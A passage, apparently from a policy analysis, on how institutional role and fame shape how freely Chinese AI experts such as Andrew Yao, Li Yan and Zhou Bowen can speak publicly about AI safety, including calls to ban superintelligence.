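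Staff at state institutes can take a narrower range of public positions but sometimes have more influence. CAICT could publish unflattering test results on Chinese coding models, because testing models is part of its job. Li Yan of CICIR could warn of loss of control while criticising Washington. Employees of either institute are unlikely to call publicly for limits that their ministry opposes.

Famous scientists have the most freedom. Andrew Yao is so well known in China and abroad that punishing him, even for signing a call to ban superintelligence, would embarrass the government. A young researcher who needs a grant, a promotion and permission to travel cannot count on the same tolerance, and may find it safer to sign such a call after Yao has.

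How freely an expert can speak also depends on their role at the time. Yao was much more guarded when he helped launch CnAISDA in Paris than when he spoke for himself in Shanghai. Zhou Bowen, who now chairs TC260's working group on AI safety, has more reason than before to clear his public remarks with officials.
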